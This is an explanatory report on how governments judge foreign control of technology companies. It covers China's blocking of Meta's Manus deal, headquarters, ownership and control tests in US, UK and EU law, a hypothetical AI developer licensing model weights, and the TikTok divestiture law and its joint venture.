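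Manus reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue eight months after launching its product, and in late December 2025 Meta announced it was buying the company for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators began reviewing the purchase in January. According to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, they included the commerce ministry, the competition authority and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. In March the authorities stopped two of the co-founders from leaving the country. On 27 April the NDRC ordered the parties to cancel the deal.

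By then Meta had already built the technology into some of its products. A person briefed on the order told the Financial Times that a completed deal is hard to undo, and that the order was mostly meant to deter similar sales and gain leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. Lee (2026) reports in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta nonetheless cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus in June. On 11 August Manus announced that it would operate independently again and delete user data generated after 29 December 2025. The company attributed this to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Meta maintained that the purchase had complied fully with the law. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation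 after acquisition falls through* (2026) describes the outcome as a rare unwinding of a high-profile cross-border technology deal.

### What the Chinese authorities relied on

The published order is one paragraph long and gives no reasons. The office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to cancel the deal. Such a review requires a Chinese target. According to The Indian Express, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials identified Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology as that target because they still regarded it as a Chinese company. On that basis, Beijing did not have to claim that technology has a nationality. Anyone who buys a Singapore parent also indirectly buys any company it keeps in Beijing.

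Technology export law is another possible ground for the order, which followed a probe into whether the deal broke export control and technology transfer laws (Small, 2026, *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*). Such laws apply when technology leaves the country. If Manus's code and know-how left China without a required permission, the breach probably happened in 2025, when the company moved, months before Meta bought it. The published order contains no finding on this.

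The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, made the broadest claim. Its editorial argued that the issue was the extent of Manus's "technological, talent, and data links with China" rather than its current status, since its early research took place in China and its core data came from there. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* presents it as Chinese law that intellectual property developed in China by domestic teams is a domestic asset wherever the holding company is registered. The article names no statute, so this is better read as an account of the regulators' attitude.

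The facts of the move are also disputed. IBTimes UK, citing the New York Times, reported that Manus had development teams in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the purchase, which is hard to reconcile with the closure of its China offices. The Global Times wrote that Manus had drastically cut its domestic team and kept only core technical staff. If some engineers were still working in China, the authorities had an ordinary territorial reason to intervene.

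The remedy suggests that technology was the main concern. According to the Journal, Beijing wanted Manus's Chinese assets restored to their original state and any transferred data or technology removed from Meta. If Beijing had cared only about ownership, it could have stopped once Meta gave up its shares.

The United States makes a similar claim about goods, since the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still apply to American items abroad. But exporters can look up which items the EAR cover, whereas Manus received a one-paragraph order after the sale had closed.

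### China's 2026 limits on AI exports

China has since made its position more explicit with its 2026 ban on exporting AI technologies. Under such a ban, the authorities can object as soon as a developer sends its model abroad, even if there is no foreign buyer.

The authorities have also turned to investors and corporate structures. IBTimes UK relays reports that American investment in major Chinese AI companies, such as Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, now needs government approval. Regulators were also reportedly moving to restrict "red chip" listings, in which a Chinese business sells shares in Hong Kong through an offshore holding company. Under such a restriction, a start-up with a Cayman parent would probably have to bring its ownership back to China before listing, and would lose the offshore parent that makes a later move abroad fairly simple.

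Duncan Clark, who chairs the consultancy BDA China, drew the lesson for founders that "if you start in China, you stay in China".

### The same company under both tests

| Company | US headquarters test | Chinese origin claim |
|---|---|---|
| A developer founded and run in Hangzhou | Covered | Chinese |
| A developer that built its product in China and then moved its management and staff to Singapore | Not covered | Chinese |
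| A Singapore developer that a Chinese company buys | Covered | Foreign, since the technology comes from Singapore |
| A developer that Chinese founders start in Singapore, with all its research there | Not covered | Probably foreign, unless the founders' own links to China are enough |

Manus fits the second row. A company in that position can raise American money and buy chips without meeting the headquarters test, but it may be unable to sell itself to an American buyer. It also cannot satisfy both governments by moving more thoroughly. Closing the China offices is good evidence under the American test that the headquarters really moved, but the Global Times cited the same closures as a reason to suspect regulatory evasion, or "Singapore washing".

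An origin test is much harder to evade than a headquarters test, because a company can move its headquarters but can't change where its first engineers wrote the code. However, there is no obvious point at which an origin test stops applying. Even if Manus had rewritten its whole product in Singapore, the editorial's reference to talent would still have covered the people who did the rewriting.

The headquarters test has the opposite weakness. It is based on the assumption that Beijing can no longer direct a company run from Singapore. The travel restrictions on the Manus founders are evidence against this, because the authorities could still put pressure on the people after the company had left. Yet Beijing fought the sale because it thought it was losing the technology, which suggests that the move had put Manus at least partly out of its reach. American officials could therefore cite Manus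 as a reason to widen their test or to leave it alone.

### Company B under both tests

In the running example, B is a Singapore company. If its managers really run it from there, its headquarters are in Singapore. If the former chief engineer ran it from his old office at A, its headquarters would be in China, and B would be a restricted-country company regardless of who owned its shares.

Because B's managers are in Singapore, the headquarters test covers B only if A is its ultimate parent. A holds 40 percent and the other shareholders can outvote it, so A is not the parent if "parent" means majority owner. If the engineer holds his 25 percent for A, then A has 65 percent and is the parent. That discovery would bring B under the headquarters test immediately, because the test is in force and applies whether or not A is on the Entity List. The discovery would have no effect today under the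 Affiliates Rule, which is suspended. The headquarters test covers only advanced chips and related items, so B could still buy American laptops.

If B ordered 1,000 H100s for its own premises in Singapore, the seller would need a licence because of the destination, wherever B was headquartered. If B installed them in Japan, the headquarters test would determine whether the seller needed one. In the example, B instead rents chips in Malaysia, so the result also depends on whether the data centre acquired the chips "for an entity" in China. That phrase is in the same provision, and BIS reads it broadly.

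Shareholdings matter less to Beijing. If A developed the model in China, it exported Chinese technology when it licensed the weights to B, which the 2026 ban may have prohibited. Even if an American company bought every share in B, B would still have only a licence to a model that A owns and that the Chinese authorities are likely to regard as Chinese.

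## Control tests: who directs a company that restricted parties do not own

Company B falls outside the ownership tests because A holds only 40 percent of it, and probably outside the headquarters test because its managers are in Singapore. But only A may update B's model, and A uses most of B's chips. Under a control test, such facts count regardless of shareholding. Anthropic's terms of service and the customer checks that BIS requires of chip exporters already refer to control, but courts have defined it mostly in other fields. The leading American case concerns a polluted chemical plant, and the leading British and European cases concern sanctions on Russia and Belarus.

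### Bestfoods: running the plant or owning the company

CPC International, a food company later renamed Bestfoods, bought a chemical business in 1965 and held it through a wholly owned subsidiary until 1972. The subsidiary's plant near Muskegon, Michigan, contaminated the soil and groundwater. The US government later sued for the cost of the clean-up under CERCLA, a 1980 law that makes anyone who operated a polluting facility liable. The subsidiary was defunct by then, so the government pursued the parent.

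In *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court rejected the reasoning of the trial judge, who had held CPC liable on little more than its ownership of the subsidiary and its control of the board. The Court held that an operator must "manage, direct, or conduct" operations related to the pollution itself, such as waste disposal or decisions about environmental compliance. Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin* quotes the Court's central point that a parent becomes an operator by running the facility, and that running the subsidiary isn't enough.

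The Court accepted that a parent may monitor its subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without operating the subsidiary's plant. It also presumed that a person who sits on both boards acts for the subsidiary when making the subsidiary's decisions. The parent does operate the plant if it runs it jointly with the subsidiary, if a shared officer in fact acts for the parent there, or if someone who works only for the parent manages the work. CPC's environmental affairs director might fit the last description, because he held no post at the subsidiary but played a prominent part in handling the plant's toxic waste. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to examine his role.

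A parent that does not operate the plant can still be liable if a court "pierces the corporate veil", disregarding the subsidiary's separate existence. Courts generally do this only if the company was misused for a wrongful purpose such as fraud, which is much harder to prove than operation of the plant.

Economic power over a plant isn't enough to make someone its operator either. Alston & Bird's *Environmental & Land Use Briefing* (2020) describes a later case, *PPG Industries v. United States*, about a chromium plant during the Second World War. The government had regulated chromium production and controlled its distribution, but the federal appeals court held that the government had not operated the plant because it had not run the operations that caused the pollution.

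### Regulation 7 and its two conditions

When the British government sanctions a person by name, he becomes a "designated person". Others may not deal with his assets or supply him with money or other economic resources without a licence. These bans extend to any company he owns or controls. Regulation 7 of *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* defines "owns or controls" by two conditions, either of which is enough.

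The majority condition covers a company if the designated person holds more than 50 percent of its shares or votes, or the right to appoint or remove most of its board. This is wider than the US 50 percent rules, which do not count board seats. The other condition covers a company if it is reasonable to expect that the designated person could, if they chose to, get its affairs run according to their wishes in significant respects, by any means. It has no percentage threshold.

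The wording comes from broadcasting law, as Mr Justice Foxton explained in the High Court's *Litasco SA v Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa SA & Anor* (2023). A 1990 statute restricted who could hold a broadcasting licence, and it counted a person without a controlling interest as a controller only if his power came from shares or votes. Parliament removed that limit in 2003, before anyone used the condition for sanctions, because the government had concluded that people could too easily avoid the definition while staying in charge.

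### Mints, Litasco and Hellard

In *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust & Anr* (Court of Appeal, 2023), a Russian bank about 99 percent owned by Russia's central bank was suing members of the Mints family in London. Britain had sanctioned Vladimir Putin and the central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina. The defendants argued that Putin or Nabiullina controlled the claimant, so a judgment in its favour would breach sanctions. The trial judge had held that control through political office did not count.

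The Court of Appeal disagreed with her. Sir Julian Flaux, who gave the judgment, found that regulation 7 does not limit how a person gets his way. He described Putin as "at the apex of a command economy" and said that in that sense Putin "could be deemed to control everything in Russia". If the result was absurd, Flaux wrote, it was for ministers and Parliament to amend the regulations.

These remarks on control were not binding. As the barristers' chambers One Essex Court notes, the court dismissed the appeal on another ground, that a judge may lawfully give judgment for a sanctioned party. The court also never examined how far Putin or Nabiullina in fact directed the bank, because the bank had conceded that they could influence it in significant respects if political control counted.

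Five weeks later, Foxton had to decide whether a Senegalese oil trader could refuse to pay a debt to Litasco, a Swiss company wholly owned by the Russian oil producer Lukoil. Britain had sanctioned neither Litasco nor Lukoil. The trader suggested that Lukoil's founder, Vagit Alekperov, controlled Litasco. But Alekperov had left Lukoil's board in April 2022 after Britain sanctioned him, and he held only 8.5 percent of the company. Foxton called the suggestion pure speculation.

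Foxton was willing to assume that Putin could take over Litasco if he decided to. He held that this was not enough, because regulation 7 concerns a designated person's existing influence over "a relevant affair of the company". If it were enough, Putin would control companies he had never heard of. The relevant affair here was how Litasco used its money, and nobody had shown that it would spend the payment as Putin wished.

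Foxton's reading is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with the words "if P chose to", which seem to describe a power the person has not used. In *Kevin Hellard & Ors v OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024), the High Court tried to reconcile the two cases. Creditors had claimed £741 million from the estate of a bankrupt Russian banker, and four collapsed Russian banks accounted for 53 percent of that sum. A Russian state agency was winding up the banks, and Nabiullina chaired its supervisory board. The banker's trustees didn't know whether they could lawfully count the banks' votes. The judge, Nicholas Thompsell, sorted control into four kinds, each requiring different proof.

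| Kind of control | What proves it |
|---|---|
| Legal control now | The company's constitution or another legal document gives the person the right to direct it |
| Actual control now | Events in which the person decided what the company did, without a legal right to do so |
| Legal control that the person could acquire | An agreement such as an option to buy a majority of the shares |
| Actual control that the person could acquire | Some particular reason to believe that he could take charge by his own choice, without a legal right |

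Thompsell thought the last kind would be very rare. In his view, a person can do something "if he chose to" only if he can do it without other people's cooperation and without consequences that would probably deter him. A billionaire does not control every listed company he could afford to buy, since the shareholders might refuse his offer. Someone with a gun does not control the shop he could rob. Nabiullina could perhaps have directed the banks' liquidators, but only with other people's help and with adverse political consequences. On the evidence he had, Thompsell found no reasonable cause to suspect that she or Putin controlled the banks, though he declined to rule definitively on the question.

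The strict reading leaves a gap, because informal control nearly always works through people who cooperate. The second kind covers an outsider whose orders a company's directors already follow. But if the directors would follow his orders and he has not given any yet, the fourth kind might not cover him.

### Government guidance and the 2026 review

The British government published its own guidance two days after the ruling in *Litasco*. In the guidance, which Thompsell quotes, the government does not presume that an official controls a private company merely because the company is based in his country. It does not treat Putin as controlling every business in Russia, and it requires evidence in each case.

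This matters for Chinese AI companies because Anthropic based its 2025 ban on the Chinese authorities' power to compel cooperation, a kind of reason that the guidance rejects. Under *Litasco*, that power would not amount to control until somebody used it. A supplier can still refuse customers for that reason, because it chooses its own terms and doesn't have to prove that they fit regulation 7.

In February 2026 the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) asked businesses how the test was working. Its *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026) focused on control because industry had found it harder to apply than ownership. Global Sanctions' *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control* (2026) reports that OFSI received 42 responses and that difficulties arose most often with Russia, state-linked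 companies, politically connected people and trusts.

The wishes condition will probably survive the review. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the government considers the control test critical to preventing circumvention and has ruled out significant changes to its wording. It is considering whether to adopt the American ownership threshold of 50 percent or more and to add together the stakes of several designated persons.

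### The EU's list of indicators

The EU gives its officials and businesses a list of signs. In its best-practices paper on sanctions, the Council of the EU (2024) names eight facts that point to control:

- the right or power to appoint or remove a majority of the board;
- having in fact appointed, through one's own votes alone, most of the board members who served in the current and previous financial years;
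- control of most of the votes through an agreement with other shareholders;
- a right to exercise a dominant influence over the company, under a contract or its articles of association;
- the power to exercise such an influence without holding the right, for example through a front company;
- the right to use all or part of the company's assets;
- managing the business as a single unit with one's own and publishing consolidated accounts;
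- sharing the company's debts or guaranteeing them.

Any one of these creates a presumption of control, which the company can rebut. The Council also lists circumstances that call for a closer look, such as a sanctioned person holding 40 percent while each of the other shareholders holds 10, a former owner who can buy the company back on favourable terms, or a new owner who used to work for the old one. Even a small sale shortly before the sanctions is a warning sign if it takes the seller below the ownership threshold.

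In English litigation over the failed Russian bank Vneshprombank, Lady Justice Falk similarly could not dispel the concern that the parties to a March 2022 transaction had arranged it to make a company called A1 look free of sanctioned controllers. A later High Court judgment in the case quotes her.

Two rulings in 2026 strengthened the EU approach. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-84/24* (2026) concerned EM System, a Lithuanian company half owned by a sanctioned Belarusian. The court held that a 50 percent stake creates a presumption of control over the company and its money, and that the company must be able to challenge this presumption. Hogan Lovells' *EM System* explains that a national court may look at the company's governance, its articles and how it functions in practice.

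The Court of Justice of the EU's *Restrictive measures* (2026) summarises the second ruling, which concerned trusts. The frozen assets included a yacht owned by a company held through a trust. The trust's terms barred any transfer to sanctioned persons and any control by them. The court held that such terms do not by themselves rule out control, because control includes "all forms of power or influence" over the assets, even where no legal link exists. National courts may infer control from needlessly complex structures, or from companies set up shortly before the sanctions took effect. This goes further than *Litasco*, in which Foxton looked for influence over the affair in question and found no evidence of it.

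### Cutting an owner off from decisions

A company with a sanctioned owner can also try to remove the owner's influence. The European Commission's November 2023 *Guidance Note* on "firewalls" describes how an EU-based company can do this while the owner keeps his frozen shares. The owner must take no part in day-to-day or business decisions and must receive nothing from the company, including dividends, loans and pay.

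A member state may appoint an independent administrator, who reports to the national authority and takes the owner's place at meetings. Or the company may build the firewall itself. In that case the Commission encourages an external audit, with access to the directors and the board minutes, and expects written undertakings from the chief executive. The national authority then checks the arrangement and confirms it in writing. If the firewall doesn't work, the presumption of control stands and the company's assets stay frozen.

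In March 2026 the Court of Justice confirmed that an asset freeze by itself bars the holder of a share certificate from attending and voting at shareholder meetings, as Agence Europe's *Freezing of funds as part of restrictive measures* reports. The firewall goes further and is meant to stop the owner's remaining influence, such as a telephone call to a manager the owner once hired.

### Control indicators for AI

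No court or regulator has published an equivalent list for AI models. The table is this report's own application of the *Bestfoods* test, regulation 7 and the EU indicators to running a model.

| Question | Legal idea it adapts | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Who may change the weights? | Directing the relevant activity, as in *Bestfoods* | Only A |
| Who holds the administrator credentials for the model and the chips? | The right to use a company's assets | A uses 600 of the 1,000 chips; the facts do not say who administers them |
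| Who sets the usage rules, such as which customers the model serves? | Dominant influence by contract | Depends on the terms of the licence |
| Who hires and dismisses the engineers? | The power to appoint managers, and the use of front persons | Unknown; A's former chief engineer is a shareholder |
| Who can end the licence? | Control "if P chose to" | Probably A, as the licensor, on the terms the licence sets |

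The first two indicators are the strongest. A company that retrains a model or runs its own jobs on the chips is doing what an access restriction is meant to limit. Usage rules are weaker evidence of control because nearly every AI company sets them. OpenAI, for example, restricts how customers use its models, but that does not give it control of their businesses. A right to end the licence is also common, and it suggests control mainly where the licensee has no other model and the licensor can withdraw it at will.

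The weight of each indicator also depends on the restriction. If the restriction limits training compute, the important fact is who decides which training runs go ahead. If it limits access to a finished model, the important fact is who can open accounts and copy the weights. *Bestfoods* supports focusing on the restricted activity, since the Court looked at decisions about waste and gave little weight to who approved the subsidiary's budget.

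### Company B under the control tests

Under the *Bestfoods* approach, A operates the model at least when it updates the weights, and it operates the 600 chips when it runs its own work on them. B looks more like the operator of the other 400, unless A also tells B what to run on them. If the former chief engineer works for B, his past at A doesn't make A the operator. A would have to give him instructions, or he would have to act for A when he makes decisions at B.

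This approach made the parent in *Bestfoods* answerable for its own conduct, and it would make A answerable for what A does with the model and the chips. It would not make B a restricted company, so a supplier could still sell B whatever A does not use.

If Britain had frozen A's assets, regulation 7 would restrict B itself. A's 40 percent does not meet the majority condition, so A would also need the engineer's 25 percent. For this purpose, it wouldn't matter whether he was A's nominee or had only agreed to vote with A, because Schedule 1 to the regulations combines the shares of people who act under a joint arrangement.

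The result under the wishes condition depends on which judgment one follows. Under the broad language of *Mints*, A probably controls B, because A can decide what happens to B's only product. Under *Litasco*, the answer would vary with the supplier. For a data centre that wants to know whether renting chips to B means supplying A, the relevant affair is the use of the chips, and A already has 600 of them. A firm that sells B accounting software would find much less evidence that A controls the relevant affair.

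The facts are incomplete for applying the *Hellard* categories. A has no majority and no known option over the engineer's shares. If it had one, B would count as controlled even before A exercised it. A's use of the chips would be good evidence of actual control if A simply took them, but weaker evidence if B's managers agreed to rent them to A at a market price. A could also threaten to end the licence. Thompsell's strict reading would probably exclude that threat, since it works only if B's managers give in, and A would lose its outlet in Singapore by carrying it out. This seems too strict for a company with a single licensed model, because its managers would know that they had no business without A.

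The EU list covers B most easily. A uses most of the computing capacity that B pays for, which comes close to a right to use part of B's assets and could be enough to raise the presumption of control. A is also the largest shareholder, and one of the other owners is a former employee, although A's 40 percent against 35 and 25 is weaker than the Council's example. B would then have to show that it takes its own decisions. The Commission's firewalls are for EU companies, but they suggest what B would have to change. A would have to stop using the chips and give up its share of the profits, and someone other than A would have to be able to update the model.

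### What the uncertainty costs suppliers

Control is hard to establish from outside. The barristers' chambers 3VB (2026) writes that, in banking transactions, direct or indirect control tends to cause the greatest difficulty in practice. In *Hellard* the trustees searched public records and engaged a corporate intelligence firm, but still didn't know how the Russian agency made its decisions. OFSI, which was a party to the case, declined to give an opinion, citing its limited resources. The trustees had to ask the court, which gave a qualified answer.

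The trustees also risked prosecution and a civil fine of up to £1 million or half the value of the funds, whichever is greater, if they wrongly treated the banks as free of sanctions. The Treasury can impose the fine on someone who had no reason to suspect a breach, which Thompsell called somewhat unfair, "if not Kafkaesque". If the trustees wrongly excluded the banks, the banks could sue them, unless they had reasonably believed that the law required the exclusion.

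A presumption moves some of this burden to the company that has the facts, but challenging the resulting restrictions can take years. EM System's banks froze its accounts in December 2020. The Court of Justice did not explain how the company could challenge the freeze until March 2026, and the case then had to return to the Lithuanian courts.

A control test covers arrangements that an ownership test misses. If a listed company cuts its stake in another company from 50 to 49.5 percent by having it issue one new share, the control test still covers that company as long as the listed company controls its board. The EU Sanctions Compliance Helpdesk notes that the EU mostly does not name controlled companies on its list, because structures change easily and people can form new entities. BIS had the same problem with Huawei's affiliates.

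Whether that gain justifies the burden may depend on what the supplier sells. A chip exporter has to decide before shipment, because it can't easily recover a server afterward. A company that rents out chips or sells access to a model can start with ordinary checks, watch for signs that someone else is directing the customer, and cut the customer off if it finds any. By then it would have supplied some compute to a restricted party, but it would not have to settle every doubtful case in advance. The exporter therefore has a stronger case for a fixed ownership percentage, or at least for an official who will answer its question, as BIS would under the Affiliates Rule when ownership is unclear.

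## Continuing ties after a sale: the TikTok law and its joint venture

The control tests depend on who directs a company now. When a restricted company has sold a business, a regulator also has to decide how much contact the seller may keep with it. An American law of April 2024, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, has an explicit rule on this. Congress passed it to separate the video app TikTok from its Chinese owner, ByteDance. To keep the app in the United States, ByteDance had to give up control of the American operations and have no "operational relationship" with them afterwards. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A year later a joint venture took over the American app, but ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the shares and, reportedly, the recommendation algorithm.

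### Three ways of being controlled by a foreign adversary

The law's text appears as a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The foreign adversary countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company is "controlled by a foreign adversary" if it meets any one of three descriptions:

- it is a foreign company with its domicile, headquarters or principal place of business in one of those countries, or organised under that country's laws;
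- foreign persons of that kind together own at least 20 percent of it, directly or indirectly;
- it is subject to the direction or control of anyone who meets either of the first two descriptions.

The first description is wider than the headquarters test in the chip rules, because incorporation in China is enough. The ownership threshold is much lower than the 50 percent BIS chose. The third description has no percentage, so it can cover a company with no Chinese shareholders if it takes orders from a Chinese company.

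The definition helps determine which apps American companies may not offer in an app store or host for American users. The ban covers apps operated by ByteDance or TikTok, by companies they own or control, or by a successor that a foreign adversary still controls. The President can add another social media app with more than a million monthly users if a foreign adversary controls its operator and he finds a significant threat to national security. Companies that supply these services, such as Apple and Google, face a penalty of up to $5,000 per user, or up to $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users.

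### The two conditions of a qualified divestiture

The ban ends if the owner carries out a "qualified divestiture", a deal that the President determines, through an interagency process, meets two conditions. A foreign adversary must no longer control the app, and the deal must rule out any operational relationship between the app's American operations and former affiliates that a foreign adversary still controls.

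The law does not define "operational relationship", but it gives as examples "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" and an agreement on data sharing. The second condition forbids both keeping such a relationship and setting one up, so the parties cannot cut their ties on the day of the sale and restore them later.

A sale can meet the first condition, on control, and fail the second, on cooperation. If an entirely American company bought the app and paid ByteDance's engineers in Beijing to keep tuning the feed, ByteDance would own none of the app and might not direct its operation, but the two companies would still be cooperating on the feed. A test of control alone could miss this arrangement because the buyer would be giving the orders.

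Congress left the decision to the President. Joe Biden delegated it to the attorney general in July 2024, but Donald Trump made the determination himself, by executive order. Anyone challenging it must file in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 90 days. The law has no procedure for withdrawing a determination if the old ties reappear, but it requires the attorney general to investigate possible violations.

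The ban took effect on 19 January 2025, and Trump postponed it five times. The law allows one extension of at most 90 days, and only if the President certifies to Congress that binding agreements for a divestiture are in place. Trump also told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. In a letter to Apple, the department wrote that the company had committed no violation and that the government irrevocably gave up its claims. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, criticised the government's position as a radical theory under which a president can nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers when they are inconvenient. The episode shows that a strict test achieves little if the official who applies it would rather keep the app running.

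### Why the courts expected a change of owner to help

ByteDance, TikTok and a group of users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld it. The court accepted that the government had compelling interests in stopping China from collecting Americans' data and from covertly manipulating what they see. Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote that the content could in principle stay the same after a divestiture, because the law was aimed at China's ability to manipulate it covertly.

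In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court affirmed the lower court's judgment based only on the government's aim of protecting Americans' data from China. Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist the Chinese government's intelligence work and to give that government access to private data. The Court reasoned that TikTok would expose Americans' data as long as China could use its control over ByteDance, and that a qualified divestiture would end this exposure.

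The users replied that worries about data could not justify a ban on cooperating over an algorithm. The Court disagreed because such cooperation could allow data to reach China. ByteDance developed the algorithm there and trained it on the data it collected. According to the government, ByteDance would not agree to stop sending American data to China for that training, and it was difficult to monitor what passed between ByteDance and its American subsidiary.

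Before requiring a sale, the government negotiated with ByteDance over a security agreement throughout 2021 and 2022, but officials concluded that the company's proposal did not adequately reduce the risks. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, thought this judgement well founded. The evidence suggested that TikTok's software was so large and complex that law enforcement might be unable to detect violations, and that Chinese agents would not fear American penalties. The case for complete separation was largely that nobody could reliably monitor compliance with a security agreement.

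The Court stressed that its holding was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate consideration, so a similar law for a Chinese chatbot would need its own evidence. The Court also did not decide whether preventing manipulation would have been enough to justify the law. Gorsuch was glad that it had not endorsed that aim, writing that "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion'".

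### What the joint venture took over and what ByteDance kept

In an executive order of 25 September 2025, Trump determined that a planned deal would be a qualified divestiture once the parties had signed the agreements to carry it out. The venture was formed on 22 January 2026. Silver Lake's press release *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* is the main source for its terms.

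The private equity firm Silver Lake, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX hold 15 percent each. Eight other investors, among them the investment office of Michael Dell, together hold about 35 percent. ByteDance's 19.9 percent makes it the largest single shareholder, as Trivium China points out in *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026), and is just below the legal limit of 20 percent. Because the law adds up the stakes of all foreign-adversary owners, an investor based in China with 0.1 percent of the shares would bring the total to that limit.

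The joint venture's board has seven members, most of them American, and includes Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok's global business. The venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, and its chief security officer, Will Farrell, both previously worked for TikTok.

| Function | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Storing and protecting American users' data | The venture, in Oracle's US cloud |
| Retraining, testing and updating the algorithm | The venture, on American users' data |
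| Reviewing the source code | The venture, with Oracle as its security partner |
| Content moderation | The venture |
| E-commerce, advertising, marketing and the link to the global app | TikTok's other US companies |

ByteDance still wholly owns those other US companies, according to a letter from Chew to employees that Zhang and Xing (2025) describe in *TikTok CEO Updates U.S. Operations, Announces New Data Security Joint Venture*.

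The New York Times reported that ByteDance would keep the algorithm and license it to the venture. The press release does not mention a licence, and Trivium China found the announcement unclear about who owned the algorithm. The parties have not disclosed how long the licence lasts, whether ByteDance supplies updates, or whether ByteDance can end the arrangement.

Fortune (2026) observed that the deal closely resembles a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier and will keep earning the company meaningful revenue. If that plan was the security agreement that officials rejected, the government accepted in 2026 much of the supervision it did not trust in 2022. The ownership has really changed, since ByteDance now holds only a fifth of the American business it used to own outright. But the Supreme Court justified the ban on cooperation over the algorithm by the difficulty of monitoring data, and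 a change in shareholdings doesn't make monitoring easier.

### Whether the licence is a forbidden tie

The fullest argument against the deal comes from a lawsuit, *Tan v. Trump*. In *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Ballou (2026), argues that the licence is exactly what the law describes, because the venture only retrains and runs an algorithm that ByteDance owns. He adds that ByteDance's companies run the app's advertising and e-commerce, and that Chew can help choose the venture's managers and approve its budget.

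Ballou also cites TikTok's own argument from 2024, when it was fighting the law in court. TikTok said then that engineers at a separated company would need ByteDance's software tools, "which the Act prohibits". It had a reason to read the law strictly because it was trying to show that a sale was impossible, whereas now it has a reason to read the law loosely.

The government's answer begins with Trump's order, which found that the deal precludes any operational relationship and stated that the venture would control the operation of the algorithm and code, as well as content decisions. The parties also describe the venture as an independent company. Their best textual argument is probably that the law bans cooperation on the *operation* of an algorithm and does not mention who owns it. A firm that licenses accounting software runs it itself, and nobody would say that the vendor helps operate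 the firm's accounts department.

That argument is plausible if ByteDance handed over a complete copy and has had nothing to do with it since. It is much weaker if ByteDance sends updates, fixes faults or can withdraw the licence. So the answer depends on terms the parties have not published.

The commercial functions are harder to defend than the licence. ByteDance's wholly owned companies manage advertising and shopping in the American app, which is an operational relationship in the ordinary sense. Their location in the United States makes no difference, because ByteDance's full ownership puts them well over the 20 percent threshold. They also manage the link with the global app, through which Americans see foreign videos, and this seems hard to do without some coordination over what enters the feed.

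The government's most detailed reasoning concerns a different law, the No TikTok on Government Devices Act of 2022, which bans TikTok, and any successor "developed or provided by" ByteDance or a company it owns, from federal devices. In July 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that the ban no longer covers the American app. The office, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, reasoned that the venture now provides the app and that ByteDance is no longer the developer because the venture is revising the app's most critical software. It also read "owned" to mean a controlling stake. In August, Vought (2026) told federal agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* that employees may use TikTok on government devices.

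The opinion mentions the ban on operational relationships but does not apply it to the licence. It treats a company with less than 20 percent foreign-adversary ownership as outside the 2024 law's definition of control, which overlooks the third part of that definition, on direction or control. It also quotes a court's remark that a reasonable person could regard a company's largest shareholder as its owner. By that standard, ByteDance could be regarded as the venture's owner, although the three managing investors together hold more shares.

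The facts in the opinion come from a letter by the venture's own general counsel, and the office conceded that different facts could call its reading into question. According to the letter, ByteDance's staff may not directly access or retrieve data from the secured American systems. A former ByteDance employee who wants to join the lawsuit under a pseudonym alleges instead that the venture's data scientists are inexperienced and need ByteDance staff, some of them in China, to help write searches of American data, and that the results often go back to ByteDance. He also alleges that the venture depends on ByteDance's engineers, lawyers and internal software, and that the two companies jointly approve new features.

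No court has tested these allegations, and the former employee has inside knowledge but also a grievance, since he was laid off. His account and the letter could still both be accurate, because ByteDance's staff might have no direct access but receive aggregated results from people who do. The dispute would then be over whether sending those results counts as "data sharing".

One part of the complaint is easier to check. Ballou notes that Apple's and Google's app stores list a ByteDance subsidiary as the American app's publisher, and that the app has the same ID number in Apple's US store as in its stores for Russia, Serbia and Pakistan. This suggests that the separation mostly affected the companies and data centres behind the app, but it doesn't show who decides what American users see.

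### The lawsuit and Congress

Two software engineers filed *Tan v. Trump* on 5 March 2026. One owns shares in Alphabet, which owns YouTube, and the other owns shares in Meta, which owns Instagram. Both claim the deal harmed them as investors in TikTok's competitors. The Meta shareholder also has a TikTok account.

On 21 May the government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the investors had sued too late and had no standing, meaning no injury that entitles them to sue, according to MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026). The investors maintain that they sued in time, as MLex's *Investors defend US case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026) reports. Whether they did may depend on when the President made his determination. They sued 161 days after the September order, past the 90-day limit, but only 42 days after the parties announced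 the finished deal. There is a reasonable case for the later date, since the order applied to a deal that was not yet final.

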